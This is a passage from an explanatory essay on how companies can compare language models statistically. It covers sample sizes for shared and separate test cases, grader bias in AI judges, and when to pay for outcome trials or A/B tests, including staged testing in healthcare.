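Giving both models the same cases can cut these numbers. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) therefore recommends a test based on the cases where only one model succeeds. If those make up a share $D$ of all cases, and the gap in success rates is $d$, the number of shared cases needed is roughly

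$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - d^2)}{d^2}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that testing both models on the same questions typically cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by about half. In this example, $D$ is then about 24%.

| Success rates | Separate cases, for each model | Shared cases, one model right on 24% | Shared cases, one model right on 15% |
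|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 180 | 110 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 745 | 460 |

Testing both models on the same cases reduces the number needed by more than it first appears, because otherwise each model needs its own set. When the models differ by ten points, 180 shared cases are as informative as 700 separate ones.

Two models can easily share the same questions on a benchmark, but sharing is harder with live customers because each customer gets only one answer. The company could run the second model in the background and ask staff to judge both answers. But the staff's opinion is another proxy, because nobody knows how the customer would have reacted to the answer that wasn't sent. If the company wants to measure what customers do, it usually needs the larger sample.

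Running each model several times on the same case also reduces the number of cases needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. Wang found that the variation between repeated answers is usually larger. If it made up two thirds of the variance in the example, ten answers per case would cut the 745 shared cases to about 300, but each model would then have about 3,000 answers to grade instead of 745. This makes sense if cases are scarce and a computer does the grading, but rarely if people do it.

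Several requests from one customer provide less information than the same number from different customers, because requests from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, and bringing it back down would take about nine times as many questions.

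Comparing more models raises the risk of a false positive. Five models make ten pairs, and if all five are equally good, the chance that at least one pair looks significantly different at the 5% level is nearly 30%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes methods for this case.

Testing on more cases doesn't correct a grader's bias. In an example by Schultzberg, an AI judge recognises 90% of good answers from the old version of a system but only 87% of those from the new version. The judge's scores then show a loss of 0.25 points when the new version is actually 2 points better. Having staff grade a sample of answers from both versions would reveal the bias.

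All these numbers are for a company that wants strong evidence of a difference. It needs such evidence if it already uses one model and switching is expensive, or if the model that scores higher costs more. If the prices are equal and the company uses neither model yet, seeing a difference where there is none does no harm, because it has to pick one anyway. With 100 shared cases, a true gap of five points and a $D$ of 24%, a company that picks the model with the higher score (and tosses a coin if they tie) will choose the better model about 85% of the time. The result would probably not be statistically significant, but it would still be a good basis for the choice.

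### When to ask for outcome evidence

A company can choose a model by score alone when the gap between models is large, mistakes would do little harm and switching is easy. For example, a firm that wants help drafting its internal newsletter can pick a model that is well ahead on a relevant benchmark, then switch if the staff complain. If the scores are close and little is at stake, the firm can save money by taking the cheaper model. Samson and colleagues found that higher quality consistently came with higher cost and energy use.

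An outcome trial is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. If the score has a chance $q$ of picking the worse model, and that mistake would cost $L$, then even a perfect trial is worth at most

$$q \times L$$

on average. Suppose the company above has a 38% chance of picking the worse finalist by score, as in the earlier example of range restriction. The worse model fails on five more requests in every hundred, and each failure costs $5 of staff time. Over 100,000 requests a year, the wrong choice would cost $25,000, so a perfect trial would be worth at most $9,500.

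A trial with 1,470 requests for each model would cost about $8,800 if checking each request costs $3. That is barely worthwhile, and a waste of money if the company expects to replace the model within six months. If the company handled a million requests a year, the same trial would be worth up to $95,000, and the company should run it.

Changes to a product that already works should have to meet a higher standard. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes that a company release a change if it raises the score enough, drop it if it lowers the score enough, and otherwise run an A/B test. The company would set the two limits using past changes whose effects on both the score and users are known.

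In his main example, scores explain 60% of the variation in those effects, and the company accepts a 10% risk that a released change does no good or does harm. Without a test, it can release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes fall between these limits and still need a test, even though the proxy is fairly good. With the Upworthy headlines, the threshold for release was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change needed a test.

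A company that looks only at its raw records may underestimate how good a proxy its benchmark is. In Schultzberg's example, random error in the scores and the A/B tests would make a proxy that explains 60% of the variation appear to explain only 24%. The same kind of error may have weakened the correlation in Booking.com's 23 comparisons.

A company that releases changes on scores alone stops learning whether the scores still predict how well changes perform, just as clinics learn nothing from the aneuploid embryos they discard. Schultzberg proposes running an A/B test on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise release on their scores.

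The case for outcome evidence is strongest where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, but an ordinary trial may be too small to show which model makes fewer such mistakes. If one model makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases and another in 2%, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 cases for each model. In a trial with 350 cases for each, the safer model would typically make three or four dangerous errors and the other seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

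*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) suggests testing AI models in stages based on the phases of clinical trials. A hospital could first test a model on past records, then let it advise a few closely supervised clinicians, and only then compare patients' outcomes on a larger scale. A high benchmark score would be a good reason to start the first stage, but not to skip the later ones.
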